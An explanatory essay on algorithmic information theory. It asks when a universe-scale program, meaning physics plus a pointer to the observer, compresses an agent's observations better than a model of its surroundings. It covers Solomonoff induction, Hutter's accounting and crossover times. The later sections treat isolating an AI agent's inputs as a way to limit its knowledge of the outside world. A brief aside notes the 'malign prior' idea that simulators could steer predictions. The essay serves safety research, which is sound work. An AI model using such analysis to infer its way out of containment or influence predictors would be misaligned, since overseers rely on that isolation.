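# When an Agent's Observations Lead It to Model the Whole World Rather Than Its Surroundings

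## What does it mean to compress what an agent observes?

An agent that predicts its observations well has found a shorter way to write them down. Algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of computer programs, makes this precise by defining the better of two models as the one that lets a shorter program reproduce everything the agent has observed. The shortest program may describe only the agent's surroundings, or it may describe an entire universe, by its laws and starting state, and pick out the agent's observations from one place inside it. What makes one kind of program shorter than the other is a question in the theory of induction, and a practical one for anyone who hopes to build an AI system whose knowledge is limited to a single room.

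An agent playing an Atari 2600 video game may observe only the screen. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which introduced a widely used test-bed for such agents, gives the frame size as 160 by 210 pixels of 7 bits each, at 60 frames a second. That makes about 14 million bits a second, or 51 billion in an hour of play. The game cartridge holds only 2 to 4 kilobytes of code. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes these games as deterministic, meaning that the history of play fully determines the next screen. A program containing the game code, a description of the console and a list of joystick movements can therefore reproduce the whole hour exactly, with no information about the building or planet the console is in. With 18 possible joystick actions, each entry in the list takes a little over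 4 bits, so the list for an hour takes about 900,000 bits, less than a fifty-thousandth of the screen record.

A second agent watches a street through a camera. The road and the housefronts hardly change, so a program can describe them once. But cars, clouds and pedestrians keep arriving from beyond the frame, and a program that describes only the street has to list each arrival. The camera also records snow, election posters, and the effects of public holidays and fuel shortages. A program that also described the regional weather, or the economy that brings lorries to the street, could predict some of what the street program has to list. It isn't obvious how much of the wider world a program can describe before further description adds more length than it saves.

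An agent's *observation channel* is everything through which data reaches it, with all the data treated as one growing string of bits. For the street agent, the channel includes the camera and any clock signal, software update or typed message. A *program* is a string of bits that a fixed computer can run. The *description length* of the observations under a given model is the number of bits in a program that reproduces them. That number includes the *unpredicted bits*, which the program must list because the model does not predict them.

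### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses a race of eight horses to explain the link. The favourite wins half the time, the next three horses win with probability 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and each of four outsiders wins one race in 64. Reporting the winner by number takes 3 bits a race. A better code assigns 0 to the favourite, 10 to the next horse, and so on up to six bits for each outsider, which lowers the average to 2 bits. Each horse's codeword has length −log2 p, where p is its probability of winning, and no code that a receiver can decode has a shorter average length. For the receiver to tell codewords apart without separators, the sum of 2^(−length) over all of them cannot exceed 1, so a short codeword for one horse leaves less of that sum for the others.

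The same formula, −log2 p bits for an event of probability p, gives the code length of each bit in a string. We can use it to compare three models on the ten-bit string 1111011110.

| Model | Probability of the whole string | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.00098 | 10 bits |
| Each bit is 1 with probability 0.8 | 0.0067 | 7.2 bits |
| Four 1s, then a 0, repeating; 99% sure of each bit | 0.90 | 0.15 bits |

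A model that gives 1 a probability of 0.8 encodes each 1 in 0.32 bits and each 0 in 2.32 bits. The higher the probability a model gives to what happens next, the fewer bits it uses to encode it.

Arithmetic coding turns these code lengths into real files. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the next symbol, keeps the part belonging to the symbol that occurred, and divides again. After ten bits under the 0.8 model, the remaining interval is 0.0067 wide. Any number inside it identifies the string to a receiver who runs the same model, and writing such a number takes at most two bits more than −log2 of the width, however long the string. A compressor such as gzip can also be turned into a predictor by compressing the data with each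 possible next symbol appended and giving more probability to the symbols that lengthen the file less. Language models train on log loss, the sum of −log2 p over the text, so training them already means searching for the shortest encoding.

The compressed size should include the model, because the receiver needs it to recover the data. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size. With the parameters included at two bytes each, the total was 140 times the size of the original. A network with only 3.2 million parameters compressed the text less, to 17.0%, but its total was far smaller, at 17.7%. The total also depends on how the model is sent. A sender could transmit the training script instead of the parameters and let the receiver repeat the training as the data arrives, though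 this takes a lot of computation. Either way, the model adds a fixed length, which becomes a smaller share of the total as the record grows. Similarly, a description of a whole universe is worth including only if it shortens the encoding of the observations by more than its own length.

### The shortest program

The models in the table all assign probabilities by a simple rule, but a program can exploit regularities that counting frequencies cannot reveal. In Bédard's example, Alice wants to send Bob the first ten billion decimal digits of π. The digits look evenly spread and independent, so a code based on their frequencies needs about 33 billion bits. Alice can instead send one line with an infinite series for π, and Bob's computer can calculate the digits from it.

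The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen reference computer output x. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) contrasts two examples. A one-line loop can print one thousand 9s in a row, but a program that prints a random thousand-digit number can do little better than quote it in full. Most strings barely compress. There are over a thousand times as many strings of n bits as programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand shrinks by more than ten bits. Chance is therefore a poor explanation when a long record does compress.

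No algorithm computes K(x) for every x. If one did, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program would be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. People can find a short program for some data, but they have no general method for showing that it is the shortest, so arguments about whether a local or a cosmic description is shorter must rely on estimates.

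The definition also depends on the choice of a reference computer, or equivalently a programming language. A program in one language runs in another once an interpreter precedes it, so K(x) in Python and K(x) in LISP differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x. Textbooks usually call the constant irrelevant because it becomes negligible for long enough strings. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, objects that this holds only if the two languages are fixed before the string grows. For a given string, someone who picks the language afterwards can make the difference as large as they like. Rathmanner and Hutter agree that for any string, however complex, some machine prints it from a one-bit program. They propose admitting only "natural" machines, those with a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but concede that nobody has agreed on a reference machine.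 *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that once everyone settles on a single well-chosen machine, the constants stay small and the exact choice matters little.

The choice of description language affects a comparison between two models of the same record, but only by a limited amount. Switching languages can change the difference between the two description lengths by at most the combined length of the two interpreters that translate each language into the other. A difference of a few dozen bits may therefore be due to the choice of language, but one that keeps growing as observations come in will eventually be too large for a switch between two fixed languages to reverse.

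### Weighing every program at once

Predicting from the single shortest program would be rash when another is only one bit longer. Ray Solomonoff's proposal of 1964 uses them all. The *Solomonoff prior* gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, and the probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output starts with x.

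(Minimal here means that the program has no superfluous bits at the end.) Rathmanner and Hutter describe M(x) as the probability that the reference computer outputs x when its program is a series of random coin flips. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Short programs dominate the prediction because if two programs reproduce the record and one is 20 bits shorter, the shorter one has about a million times the weight.

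The prior guarantees that a predictor using it needs at most ℓ more bits to encode any data, however long, than a rival predictor whose program has ℓ bits. When a deterministic program of K bits generates the data, the probability that the predictor does not assign to the correct next bit, summed over the infinite future, is at most K × ln 2. If a game and its console take 100,000 bits to describe and nobody touches the joystick, this total is below 70,000. Each wrong guess adds at least 0.5 to the total, so the predictor will only ever guess fewer than 140,000 bits wrong, which is about a hundredth of a second of screen output. The guarantee assumes that the data come from a computable process, possibly with randomness in it.

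No computer can run this predictor, as Sterkenburg shows with a short argument. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives probability at most one half. An algorithm produces this sequence, so a universal predictor should learn it, but the computable predictor loses at least one bit at every step. A computer can still approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of those that have printed x so far. The predictions are ratios of two such sums, so their approximations can get worse before they improve, with no indication of how much error remains.

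Trained networks are another kind of approximation, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how much of the guarantee still holds for them. If a network's expected log loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by η bits, its extra prediction error, averaged over environments by prior weight, is only of order η. In a particular environment of complexity K, the extra error can reach the order of η × 2^K, and for infinitely many environments some predictor within the permitted gap has an error that large. Ignoring constants, a gap of a thousandth of a bit allows an error of about 1,000 in an environment of 20 bits, where the exact predictor's error is of order 20. Replacing the ideal predictor's predictions with coin flips after an opening that the ideal predictor considers very unlikely produces such a predictor. These openings are rare, so the change barely raises the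 average loss. A trained model's near-optimal overall performance therefore doesn't show what it would predict in an unusual, complicated world.

### Local and universe-scale models

A *local model* describes only the agent's surroundings and treats whatever enters from outside as unexplained input. Its description length is the length of the program for the surroundings plus the number of bits the program doesn't predict. The game cartridge with its list of joystick movements and the street program with its list of arrivals are both local models.

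A *universe-scale model* describes a whole world by its laws and starting state and reads the agent's observations off from one place in it. It needs an extra part, the *pointer*, which specifies where in that world, and in what form, the observations occur. Its description length is the laws and starting state, plus the pointer, plus whatever bits remain unpredicted. Some probably will remain: if physics is random at bottom, as quantum mechanics suggests, even a complete set of laws gives only probabilities, and the program has to list the outcomes. The pointer is easy to overlook. When Rathmanner and Hutter motivate the Solomonoff prior, they imagine the world as a single program whose output simply is the string of observations, although a program that computed a universe would output a great deal besides one camera's feed. (Hutter has a separate theory of what it costs to locate the observer.)

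Many researchers would use the term "world model" for either a model of the whole world or a model of the agent's surroundings. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds the term applied to predictors of physical dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly, as a learned representation of aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. A model of one Atari game meets this definition. Zhu does distinguish an environment, such as a particular home or office, from the world that contains many environments, but uses "world" there to express the aim of learning things that carry over from one environment to the next. A household robot's model could be general in this sense and still be local, if it captured what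 all kitchens have in common but not what outside the house causes the doorbell to ring.

### Length, memory and time

The size of a model can mean the length of its program, the memory the program uses while it runs, or the time it takes to run. An Atari game is small by all three measures. Bellemare and colleagues report 2 to 4 kilobytes of code, 128 bytes of working memory and a 1.19 megahertz processor, which allows about 20,000 clock cycles per frame. Their software runs the games at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the original speed.

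In other cases, the shortest program is not the fastest or the one that uses the least memory. The program for π fits on a line, but with the series that Alice sends, it would take an extremely long time to get ten billion digits right. A table of those digits would be enormous but could return them immediately. A universe-scale model is the extreme case, since its laws might be brief, but its memory has to hold the state of everything and it has to simulate all of history until the camera is switched on. The Solomonoff prior penalizes only length, so it ignores running time even when comparing the game cartridge with a program that would need longer than the age of the universe to print a single frame. Adding a penalty for memory or time can change which of the two ranks higher.

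## When is a whole universe the shortest description of one camera's record?

Suppose we compare programs only by their length and ignore running time. A camera stands on a shelf in an ordinary living room and records for a year. One program reproduces the recording by describing the room. Another simulates the universe from the big bang onwards and reads off what this one camera picks up. There is a serious argument that the second program could be shorter, because physics takes fewer bits to write down than a room does.

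### One program for the universe and one for the camera

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives the comparison an exact form. The observer is a video camera, which avoids arguments about what a human being perceives. A program q generates the universe, which Hutter pictures as the data file of a high-resolution 3D film of everything that ever happens. A second program, s, takes this file as input and extracts the camera's recording from it. Since s has to contain the camera's position, the direction it faces and what it can register, s is the pointer. Among all pairs of programs that reproduce the recording so far without a wrong bit, Hutter's rule selects the pair with the smallest

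Length(q) + Length(s),

and that pair then forecasts what the camera will record next. (For theories that get some bits wrong, Hutter adds the length of a table that corrects them.)

The rule allows a simple universe to lose to a more complicated one if the observer's place in the simple one takes too long to describe. Hutter illustrates this with the astronomical tables available in the year 1600. In the geocentric model, planets move at varying speeds on epicycles around the Earth, and astronomers had to fit many parameters by hand, so q is long. But its output is more or less what an astronomer on Earth writes down, so s is short. The heliocentric model has a simpler q, and its s needs a coordinate transformation to turn orbits around the Sun into positions in the sky of a moving Earth. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better only if

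Length(q, geocentric) − Length(q, heliocentric) > Length(s, heliocentric) − Length(s, geocentric).

The heliocentric description is shorter overall only if it saves more bits on planetary motion than the change of viewpoint adds. Copernicus's version did not predict better at first, so its only advantage was simplicity. Kepler's refinements then made it more accurate as well, so the geocentric model takes a further penalty for the bits it gets wrong.

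### A universe that contains every record

If the rule left out Length(s), it would always select a trivial program for q, such as one that writes the natural numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). The resulting string, 11011100101..., contains every finite string somewhere, including the living-room recording and the film of the entire universe. The program takes only a line or two of code, which is far shorter than any program that encodes physics.

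The pointer then has to give the position where the recording starts. A typical string of n bits first appears around position 2^n, and writing down a number that large takes about n bits, so the pointer is about as long as the recording. The program, which Hutter calls a theory of nothing, is also useless for forecasting, because the string contains the recording so far followed by every possible continuation, with all continuations of the same length appearing equally often.

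The same accounting applies to some arguments for a multiverse. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) criticises the physicist Max Tegmark's argument that an ensemble of universes has a shorter description than a single one. Tegmark's example is that a typical integer n takes about log2 n bits to write, while a very short program lists all the integers. He is right about integers, but a camera records events in only one universe. Reproducing the recording requires picking that universe out of the ensemble, which adds back the bits that the ensemble saved.

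Hutter calculates this for the largest multiverse that programs can generate, in which a short master program runs every possible program and so produces every computable universe. To locate our universe, the pointer must contain q, the program that generates it. The total length is therefore Length(q) + Length(s) plus a constant for the master program. This multiverse is never a better description than the best single universe, but it is only slightly worse.

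### What physics and the pointer cost

Hutter estimates the length of q by counting pages. The standard model of particle physics together with gravity fits on one line, and its twenty or so constants bring this to a page. Defining the symbols takes a second page, and the underlying mathematics of numbers and sets takes a third. Turning this into a program that simulates a universe brings the total to about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. Hutter conjectures that the shortest program is much shorter, perhaps a tenth of that length. Hutter says these are quick guesses. The underlying theory's axioms are probably inconsistent, and it doesn't predict the outcomes of random events. The page count also leaves out the universe's initial state.

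The pointer looks very short by comparison. The simulation gives the date at which each star forms, so a program can sort the stars by age and identify the Sun by its number in the list. Hutter takes 10^11 galaxies with 10^11 stars each and multiplies by three to allow for earlier generations of stars. A number up to 3 × 10^22 takes about 75 bits. Choosing the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and choosing one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. Coordinates in space and time would take more bits, but only about 820 are needed to specify a position within the visible universe and its history to a precision of one Planck length and one Planck time, the scales at which current physics breaks down.

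A program that starts from the room has to describe the room's starting state. A room of 50 cubic metres contains about 10^27 air molecules, and the entropy of air at room temperature is roughly 35 bits per molecule, so an exact description of the air alone takes about 4 × 10^28 bits. Few of those bits affect the camera's record, so a fairer minimum counts only what the camera can detect. A compressed 2-megabyte photograph of the room is 16 million bits.

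Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, makes a similar comparison for a human brain, whose memory capacity is at least in the petabyte range. Describing a brain state assembled at random would take about that much data, but a state that some person was actually in should take far less, because a program could simulate the universe and extract it.

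| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Known physics, naive program | 160,000 |
| Known physics, conjectured shortest program | 16,000 |
| Pointer to the Sun, the Earth and one person | 111 |
| One compressed photograph of the room | 16 million |
| A brain's memory, at one petabyte | 8 × 10^15 |
| The exact state of the air in the room | 4 × 10^28 |

On these figures, the shortest program for physics plus the pointer is about a thousand times shorter than a single photograph. The same program would also reproduce the rest of the year's recording, including every visitor and every change in the light from the window. It would not need to describe the sofa, the books or the camera, because the simulation would produce them. Leuenberger's argument and this reading of the table both assume that the laws and the starting state determine everything that happens afterwards. Leuenberger says explicitly that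 he makes this assumption for simplicity.

### Simulating the room, the Earth or everything

Mark Xu compares programs of different scales in the essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The task is to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and their immediate surroundings. A second simulates the whole Earth and looks up what that person types, and a third simulates the universe from the beginning of time and does the same. (Xu also considers a program that simulates some other universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, which gives those inhabitants a chance to steer the predictions.)

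Xu thinks the program for the universe is probably simpler than the programs for the Earth or a part of it, because the universe began in a simpler state. A simulation that begins with the big bang can start from something close to a uniform gas and let the laws of physics produce the rest. One that begins with the Earth as it was last Tuesday has to specify the coastlines, the cities, the weather and the contents of everyone's memory, and it still has to locate one person among billions.

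A description of everything can be shorter than a description of one part. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, compares the universe to a picture of the Mandelbrot set, a shape with intricate detail at every magnification. A short program can draw it by repeating z → z² + c for each point c and checking whether the result stays bounded. Similarly, a program that contains a simple early state of the universe and the equations of motion completely describes the later state, however complicated it looks.

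Xu cautions that the pointer to a person's typing is probably very complicated in a simulated universe, whereas the typing is easy to find in a simulation built around that person. Hutter's 111 bits are only the length of three numbers that pick items from three lists. They omit the code needed to produce those lists, which must recognise a star, a planet or a person in a simulation made of particles and fields. They also omit the step from a person to a string of bits.

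In the discussion under *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Paul Christiano illustrates what a program that only simulates physics is missing. Suppose the laws of physics were those of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. A set of data on Earth might then be the magnetisation of part of a hard drive moving through the grid at high speed. No small change to the program that updates the cells would make it print those data. The program would need a lot of extra code to follow the drive and translate patterns of cells into zeros and ones.

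For the camera, the shortest method may be to read its data cable. A simulation of the universe already contains the lens, the sensor and the electronics that turn light into a signal, so the pointer only has to find the cable, follow it as the Earth turns, and convert voltages into bits at the right intervals. This could easily take thousands of bits, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. But in a deterministic universe the pointer could be almost 2 megabytes long, far more than that, before the universe program became longer than one photograph. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of induction for agents that are part of the world they model, takes a similar view, accepting that the "bridge rule" connecting the world to the agent's inputs makes the agent's environment more complex, but judging the increase small compared with the information needed to specify the state of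 the universe. Xu's reservation therefore makes the result less certain but does not reverse it.

### If events are random

Determinism is a much bigger problem for the argument. In standard cosmology, a simple starting state does not lead to one particular living room. Tegmark points out that if matter had started out exactly uniform and followed classical laws, it would still be exactly uniform today. Galaxies formed because the uncertainty principle rules out perfect uniformity, and gravity amplified the tiny irregularities. The simple function cosmologists use to describe the early universe gives the statistics of these irregularities, but not their locations. Later quantum events add more accidents, and chaotic processes amplify some of them until they affect weather, genes and what people put on their shelves.

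Hutter has a version of the selection rule for a universe with chance in it, which minimises

Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log2 P(recording)|.

Here Q is a program that computes the probability of each possible history of the universe, and S computes the probability of each possible recording given a history. P(recording) is the probability that Q and S together assign to what the camera actually recorded. The last term is the same code length as in the horse race. Hutter notes that this term is huge for modern physical theories, however elegant their laws.

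P(recording) adds up the probabilities of the histories that could have led to the recording, so the program needs bits only for accidents that leave some trace in it. An atom that decays unnoticed in another galaxy adds no bits. But the titles on the bookshelf, the position of a cup and the grain of the floorboards are visible results of accidents. If most of the 16 million bits in the photograph record things like these, the universe program has to specify them much as the local program does, and its thousandfold advantage disappears. The program also needs bits for when the visitors arrive and what they wear, which a deterministic simulation would have produced without extra bits.

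Both programs need some of the same bits, which don't affect the comparison. If a random-number device in view of the camera displays one quantum-generated bit a second, it adds 86,400 bits a day to either description. The universe program can still save bits through regularities and the common origins of things in the recording. Physics makes some rooms far more probable than others, so 16,000 bits of laws would in principle include a complete statistical account of what rooms look like, whereas a local program has to spell out its own. The accidents that shaped the English language also need to be encoded only once. After the camera has recorded a few book spines, later ones take fewer bits to encode, as do newspapers and parcel labels. But a local program can also store a vocabulary, and would need about as many bits for the arbitrary spellings. It is at a greater disadvantage when the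 newspaper on the table and the television in the corner both report an election that happened elsewhere. A model of the election can account for both reports, while a program limited to the room must either list both or contain some rule that connects them. The total savings are hard to estimate and may not exceed the length of the laws and the pointer.

Chance also makes the pointer more complex than Hutter's figures suggest. Star number 4 × 10^21 is the same star every time a deterministic simulation runs, but in a random universe it differs between histories, and in nearly all of them it has no camera nearby. The pointer must then either specify a search for a camera that fits a description, or give a fixed place, in which case the low probability of finding a suitable camera there adds to the last term of the formula.

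The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics removes chance from the laws by having every outcome occur in some branch of a single universal wavefunction. Tegmark uses it to argue that the universe as a whole may contain almost no information. The program would specify a simple initial wavefunction and the equation that governs it, and the simulation would contain all the branches, including one where the Earth forms a metre further north. But he also says that any one branch takes an enormous amount of information to describe. In one of his examples, an experimenter called Angélica measures the spins of n silver atoms, each with an even chance of being up or down. The full wavefunction contains all 2^n sequences of results and is easy to describe, but it still takes n bits to pick out the sequence that one Angélica has written in her notebook. Many worlds therefore moves the bits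 that describe the accidents into the pointer, as the list of all binary numbers did, and Length(q) + Length(s) is no smaller.

Ćirković (2001), in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, argues that the only information that matters to physics is what is visible within a branch. That is the right standard for a camera, which records one branch, though it may be too strict for cosmology. Ćirković also doubts that the universe as a whole is as simple as Tegmark supposes. Tegmark's proposal holds only if the universe evolves strictly deterministically and its branches never influence one another. It would fail if evaporating black holes destroy information, as Stephen Hawking once proposed.

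Another possibility is that quantum events only look random. Hutter mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that a short program generates them all, as a short program generates the digits of π. If so, the deterministic comparison in the table would hold, and a very short description of the living-room recording would exist, but an agent could use it for prediction only after finding that program.

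### The observer as the fixed centre

The opposite approach puts the observer at the centre and describes the world from there. Hutter's example is a young child who believes it is the centre of the world and is always at position (0, 0, 0). The child's model needs no pointer. Nor does it have to explain why the child is this person and not another, a question that a model with billions of equivalent people leaves unanswered. Hutter accepts that egocentric and geocentric views remain useful, and that switching between them and the larger picture takes extra work.

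An egocentric model can be large. Geocentric astronomy put the observers' planet at the centre and still covered the Sun, the planets and the stars. But a fixed centre is a disadvantage when the observer moves. If someone turns the camera on the shelf, a model centred on the camera has to make the whole room, including the people in it, swing round and stop at the same instant. It is usually shorter to describe a still room and a turning camera, just as it was shorter to describe a moving Earth. If the camera never moves, describing it this way saves almost nothing, and an egocentric description can leave out the change of viewpoint with almost no loss.

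In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller makes a rigorous theory out of the egocentric approach. Its single postulate is that universal induction determines the chances of what an observer sees next, given only the observer's present state. The theory does not assume a world or any physical laws, but Müller derives that it will seem to the observer that there is an external world that follows simple, probabilistic laws. An agent could therefore start with only its own observations and still come to predict them as if it lived in a larger world.

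The Solomonoff prior treats the choice similarly, since a program that reproduces the recording doesn't have to be a universe followed by a pointer. The length of Hutter's best pair, plus a constant for joining the two parts, is an upper limit on the length of the shortest program. Some other program might be shorter, with the laws and the camera's viewpoint so thoroughly mixed that nobody could separate them.

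## How does the isolation of the inputs change which model is shorter?

A theory can be worth having even if it explains only part of what an observer records. The heliocentric model predicts where the planets will be, but if the record also includes passing cars, it leaves their positions blank. Hutter deals with partial theories by adding a table, b, that lists every bit the theory gets wrong or doesn't predict. The best theory is then the one with the smallest

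Length(q) + Length(b) + Length(s).

In a local model, q describes the room or the street, and s is very short because the model is already centred on the agent's inputs. Anything unforeseen that comes in from outside goes into b, so b grows as the agent keeps observing and the outside world affects the data, while q and s stay the same length. A universe-scale model starts with a longer q and s, but its b may grow more slowly.

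How much more slowly depends on the agent's inputs. An observation channel is *isolated* if its data carry little or no information about anything beyond the agent's surroundings, and *connected* if its data keep carrying information about the wider world.

### The crossover

Suppose the local model takes L bits to write down and then misses r_L bits a second. After t seconds its description length is L + r_L × t. The universe-scale model takes U bits, including its pointer, and misses r_U bits a second, so its description length is U + r_U × t. The two are equal when

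t = (U − L) / (r_L − r_U).

Before that time the local model is shorter. Afterwards the universe-scale model is shorter, provided that it really does miss fewer bits.

This example assumes that L is 50,000 bits and U is 300,000 bits, which are both in a reasonable range. A 4-kilobyte game cartridge holds about 33,000 bits, and Hutter's naive program for physics takes 160,000 bits, which would leave 140,000 bits of U for the pointer.

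| Bits saved by the universe-scale model | Time until it is shorter |
|---|---|
| 1 a second | 2.9 days |
| 0.001 a second | 7.9 years |
| None | Never |

The rate of saving matters far more here than the exact length of physics. If U were ten times as large, the crossover in the first row would come after 34 days, and the last row would stay the same. The formula assumes a steady saving. If the saving varies, the universe-scale model gives the shorter total description once it has saved more than U − L bits in total. With these figures, that never happens if the saving stops after 100,000 bits, however long the agent observes.

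The same reversal happens with much smaller models. The essay *Message Length* analyses a stream of bits of unknown origin using models that predict each bit from the previous n bits, and adds 32 bits to a model's length for each probability it stores. On a sample of 500 bits, the total length is 531 bits with a biased-coin model and 695 with a three-bit model. On 10,000 bits, the coin's total is 10,003 and the three-bit model's is 8,903, the lowest of any model tried. The three-bit model is 224 bits longer than the coin but saves about 0.13 bits per bit of data, so its total becomes the shorter one after roughly 1,700 bits. A nine-bit model fits the data best, but its stored probabilities take up 16,384 bits, which makes it a poor choice at this sample size.

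A predictor can benefit from the larger model before the crossover. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, compared two models on Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One predicts each character from the previous character, and the other from the previous two. The second model has more probabilities to learn, and after 100,000 characters it is about 40,000 bits behind. It predicts better from then on, but doesn't make up the deficit until about character 310,000. A Bayesian mixture of the two, which is a small version of the Solomonoff prior, follows the simpler model for all of those 210,000 characters. Van Erven and colleagues built a predictor that switches almost as soon as the second model starts to do better. Their predictor is a computer program, so the full Solomonoff prior already gives weight to predictors of this type. An agent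 that can learn a larger model in the background might therefore start using it well before the time the formula gives.

### What exactly to compare

Neither side of this comparison is the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of the record x, which already takes the minimum over local and universe-scale models together. It makes no sense to ask whether K(x) is smaller "under" one model or the other. The two lengths to compare are

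K_local(x), the length of the shortest local program that outputs x, and

K_universe(x), the length of the shortest universe-scale program that outputs x.

K(x) is at most the smaller of these.

The shortest local program after a year of observation may differ from the shortest one after a day. A program for a street can store the average number of lorries on each weekday, or a whole bus timetable, which makes L slightly larger. So r_L should be the rate of unpredicted bits that remains once the local model has stored every pattern worth storing. This makes the crossover later than one might expect. The outside world may be full of regularities, but they may give a universe-scale model little advantage if a local program can copy them in a few lines.

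Models of intermediate size, such as one of the town or the region, each have their own crossover. The compression figures that Delétang and colleagues report for English Wikipedia imply such a sequence. If the rates held for longer texts, their 3.2-million-parameter network would give a smaller total than any Chinchilla model for texts up to about 35 gigabytes. The 1-billion-parameter Chinchilla would then be best up to 1.1 terabytes, the 7-billion one up to 6.6 terabytes, and the 70-billion one beyond that.

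An agent's model might not go through all the sizes between a street and a universe. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) discusses the theory that general relativity holds everywhere except around the star Alpha Centauri. This theory agrees with practically all the data, but the exception makes it longer without making it more accurate. A model that simulates the physics of a town has a similar problem, because it needs extra bits to specify the town's boundary and list whatever crosses it. A town model made of timetables and traffic statistics avoids this because it doesn't contain the laws of physics.

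### Noise

Thermal noise in a camera sensor, like the random-number device in the living room, raises r_L and r_U equally, so Hutter can leave it out of the comparison in his table b. A better model doesn't compress random bits any further. When Delétang and colleagues ran their compressors on a gigabyte of random data, gzip left its size unchanged and the largest Chinchilla model made it 0.8% bigger, even without counting the model's parameters.

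So a channel can carry a lot of unpredictable data from outside and still be isolated. Isolation depends on how much of the data a model of the outside would predict but a local model would not.

Noise delays the crossover if it hides a signal. Suppose a lamp across the street is on or off each second, in a pattern that the universe-scale model predicts perfectly and the local model cannot predict at all. The universe-scale model then saves 1 bit a second. If glare makes the camera misread the lamp 10% of the time, the saving falls to 0.53 bits a second. At 45%, the saving is 0.007 bits a second and the crossover moves from 2.9 days to about 400 days. The saving disappears only when the readings are wrong exactly half the time, because they then carry no information about the lamp.

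*Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* makes a related proposal, that training a learning system such as a neural network connects two distant inputs or outputs only if the corresponding parts of the environment share information. If so, nothing in training on an isolated channel would lead a network to model the outside. The argument assumes that an untrained network passes on almost no information. A commenter who examined untrained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, disagrees. The commenter says that every possible connection is open at the start and that training mostly removes the ones that aren't useful. Experiments on trained networks are a better guide to what they learn than either account.

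### Three meanings of isolation

When people call a system isolated, they may mean that nothing enters it while it runs, that the outside world didn't make its contents, or that its actions don't affect anything outside it. A system can have any of these properties without the others, and they have different effects on which model is shorter.

If nothing enters the system while it runs, outside events give the universe-scale model no new advantage, however long the agent observes. This condition is easy to break by accident. A software update, an occasional clock correction or a human player is enough. If an agent watches someone else play an Atari game, listing the joystick movements can take up to 250 bits a second. A local model can predict many of the movements from what is on the screen, but it can't predict that the player will stop because the phone rings.

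Even if nothing enters an agent's surroundings from outside, their contents may carry information about the world that made them. Müller, in *Information-theoretic idealism*, imagines removing the Earth from the universe, stopping all change on it and handing it to infinitely capable scientists. He argues that they could use the information in the Earth alone to build an artificial universe around it that gave almost the same predictions for the Earth's future as the real one. He uses the example to motivate a theory that starts from the observer's state and derives the external world from it, and he thinks the point also holds for structures smaller than a planet. The stopped Earth receives nothing from outside, but it still contains photographs of stars, impact craters and astronomy books. In the crossover calculation, contents like these give a universe-scale model a single reduction in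 description length, spread over the time the agent takes to come across them.

Whether an agent's actions can reach the outside world matters enormously for safety, but the formula doesn't include it. The shortest model for an agent that only watches a webcam may be of the whole universe, even though the agent can't change anything. An agent that sends commands to a factory and never receives feedback can do a lot of damage, but the commands give it no new data about the world. Actions affect the comparison only when their results return through the inputs. The agent can then run experiments, which can reveal things about the outside that passive observation would reveal very slowly or never. Anyone who wants to limit an agent's knowledge to a sealed room therefore has to check what enters the room and where its furniture came from, as well as what the agent can send out.

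### Four channels

| Channel | Does outside information enter while it runs? | Did the outside world make the contents? | What can a universe-scale model save? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rule-based game | No | Only the choice of rules | At most the length of the game program |
| Game with human artwork | No | Yes | A single amount, possibly large |
| Camera at a window | Yes | Yes | A little, continuously |
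| Internet text | Yes | Yes | A lot, continuously |

In a closed game, the rules, the starting position and the agent's own moves determine everything on the screen. The agent knows its moves, so neither model has to list them, and b stays empty. The local model then needs only L bits, so the universe-scale model can be shorter only if U is smaller than L. That seems impossible for a game whose rules fit into a few hundred bits. It is less clear for a 4-kilobyte Atari cartridge, which is twice as long as Hutter's conjectured shortest program for physics. If the universe is deterministic and the pointer is short, a program that simulates everything and locates the console could conceivably be shorter than the local model, even though nothing outside the game affects the inputs. If events are random, the universe-scale model also has to specify the accidents that led the programmers to write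 this particular game, which probably adds back most of the bits in the cartridge. It is therefore safer to conclude that the local model is shorter when the game is small and abstract.

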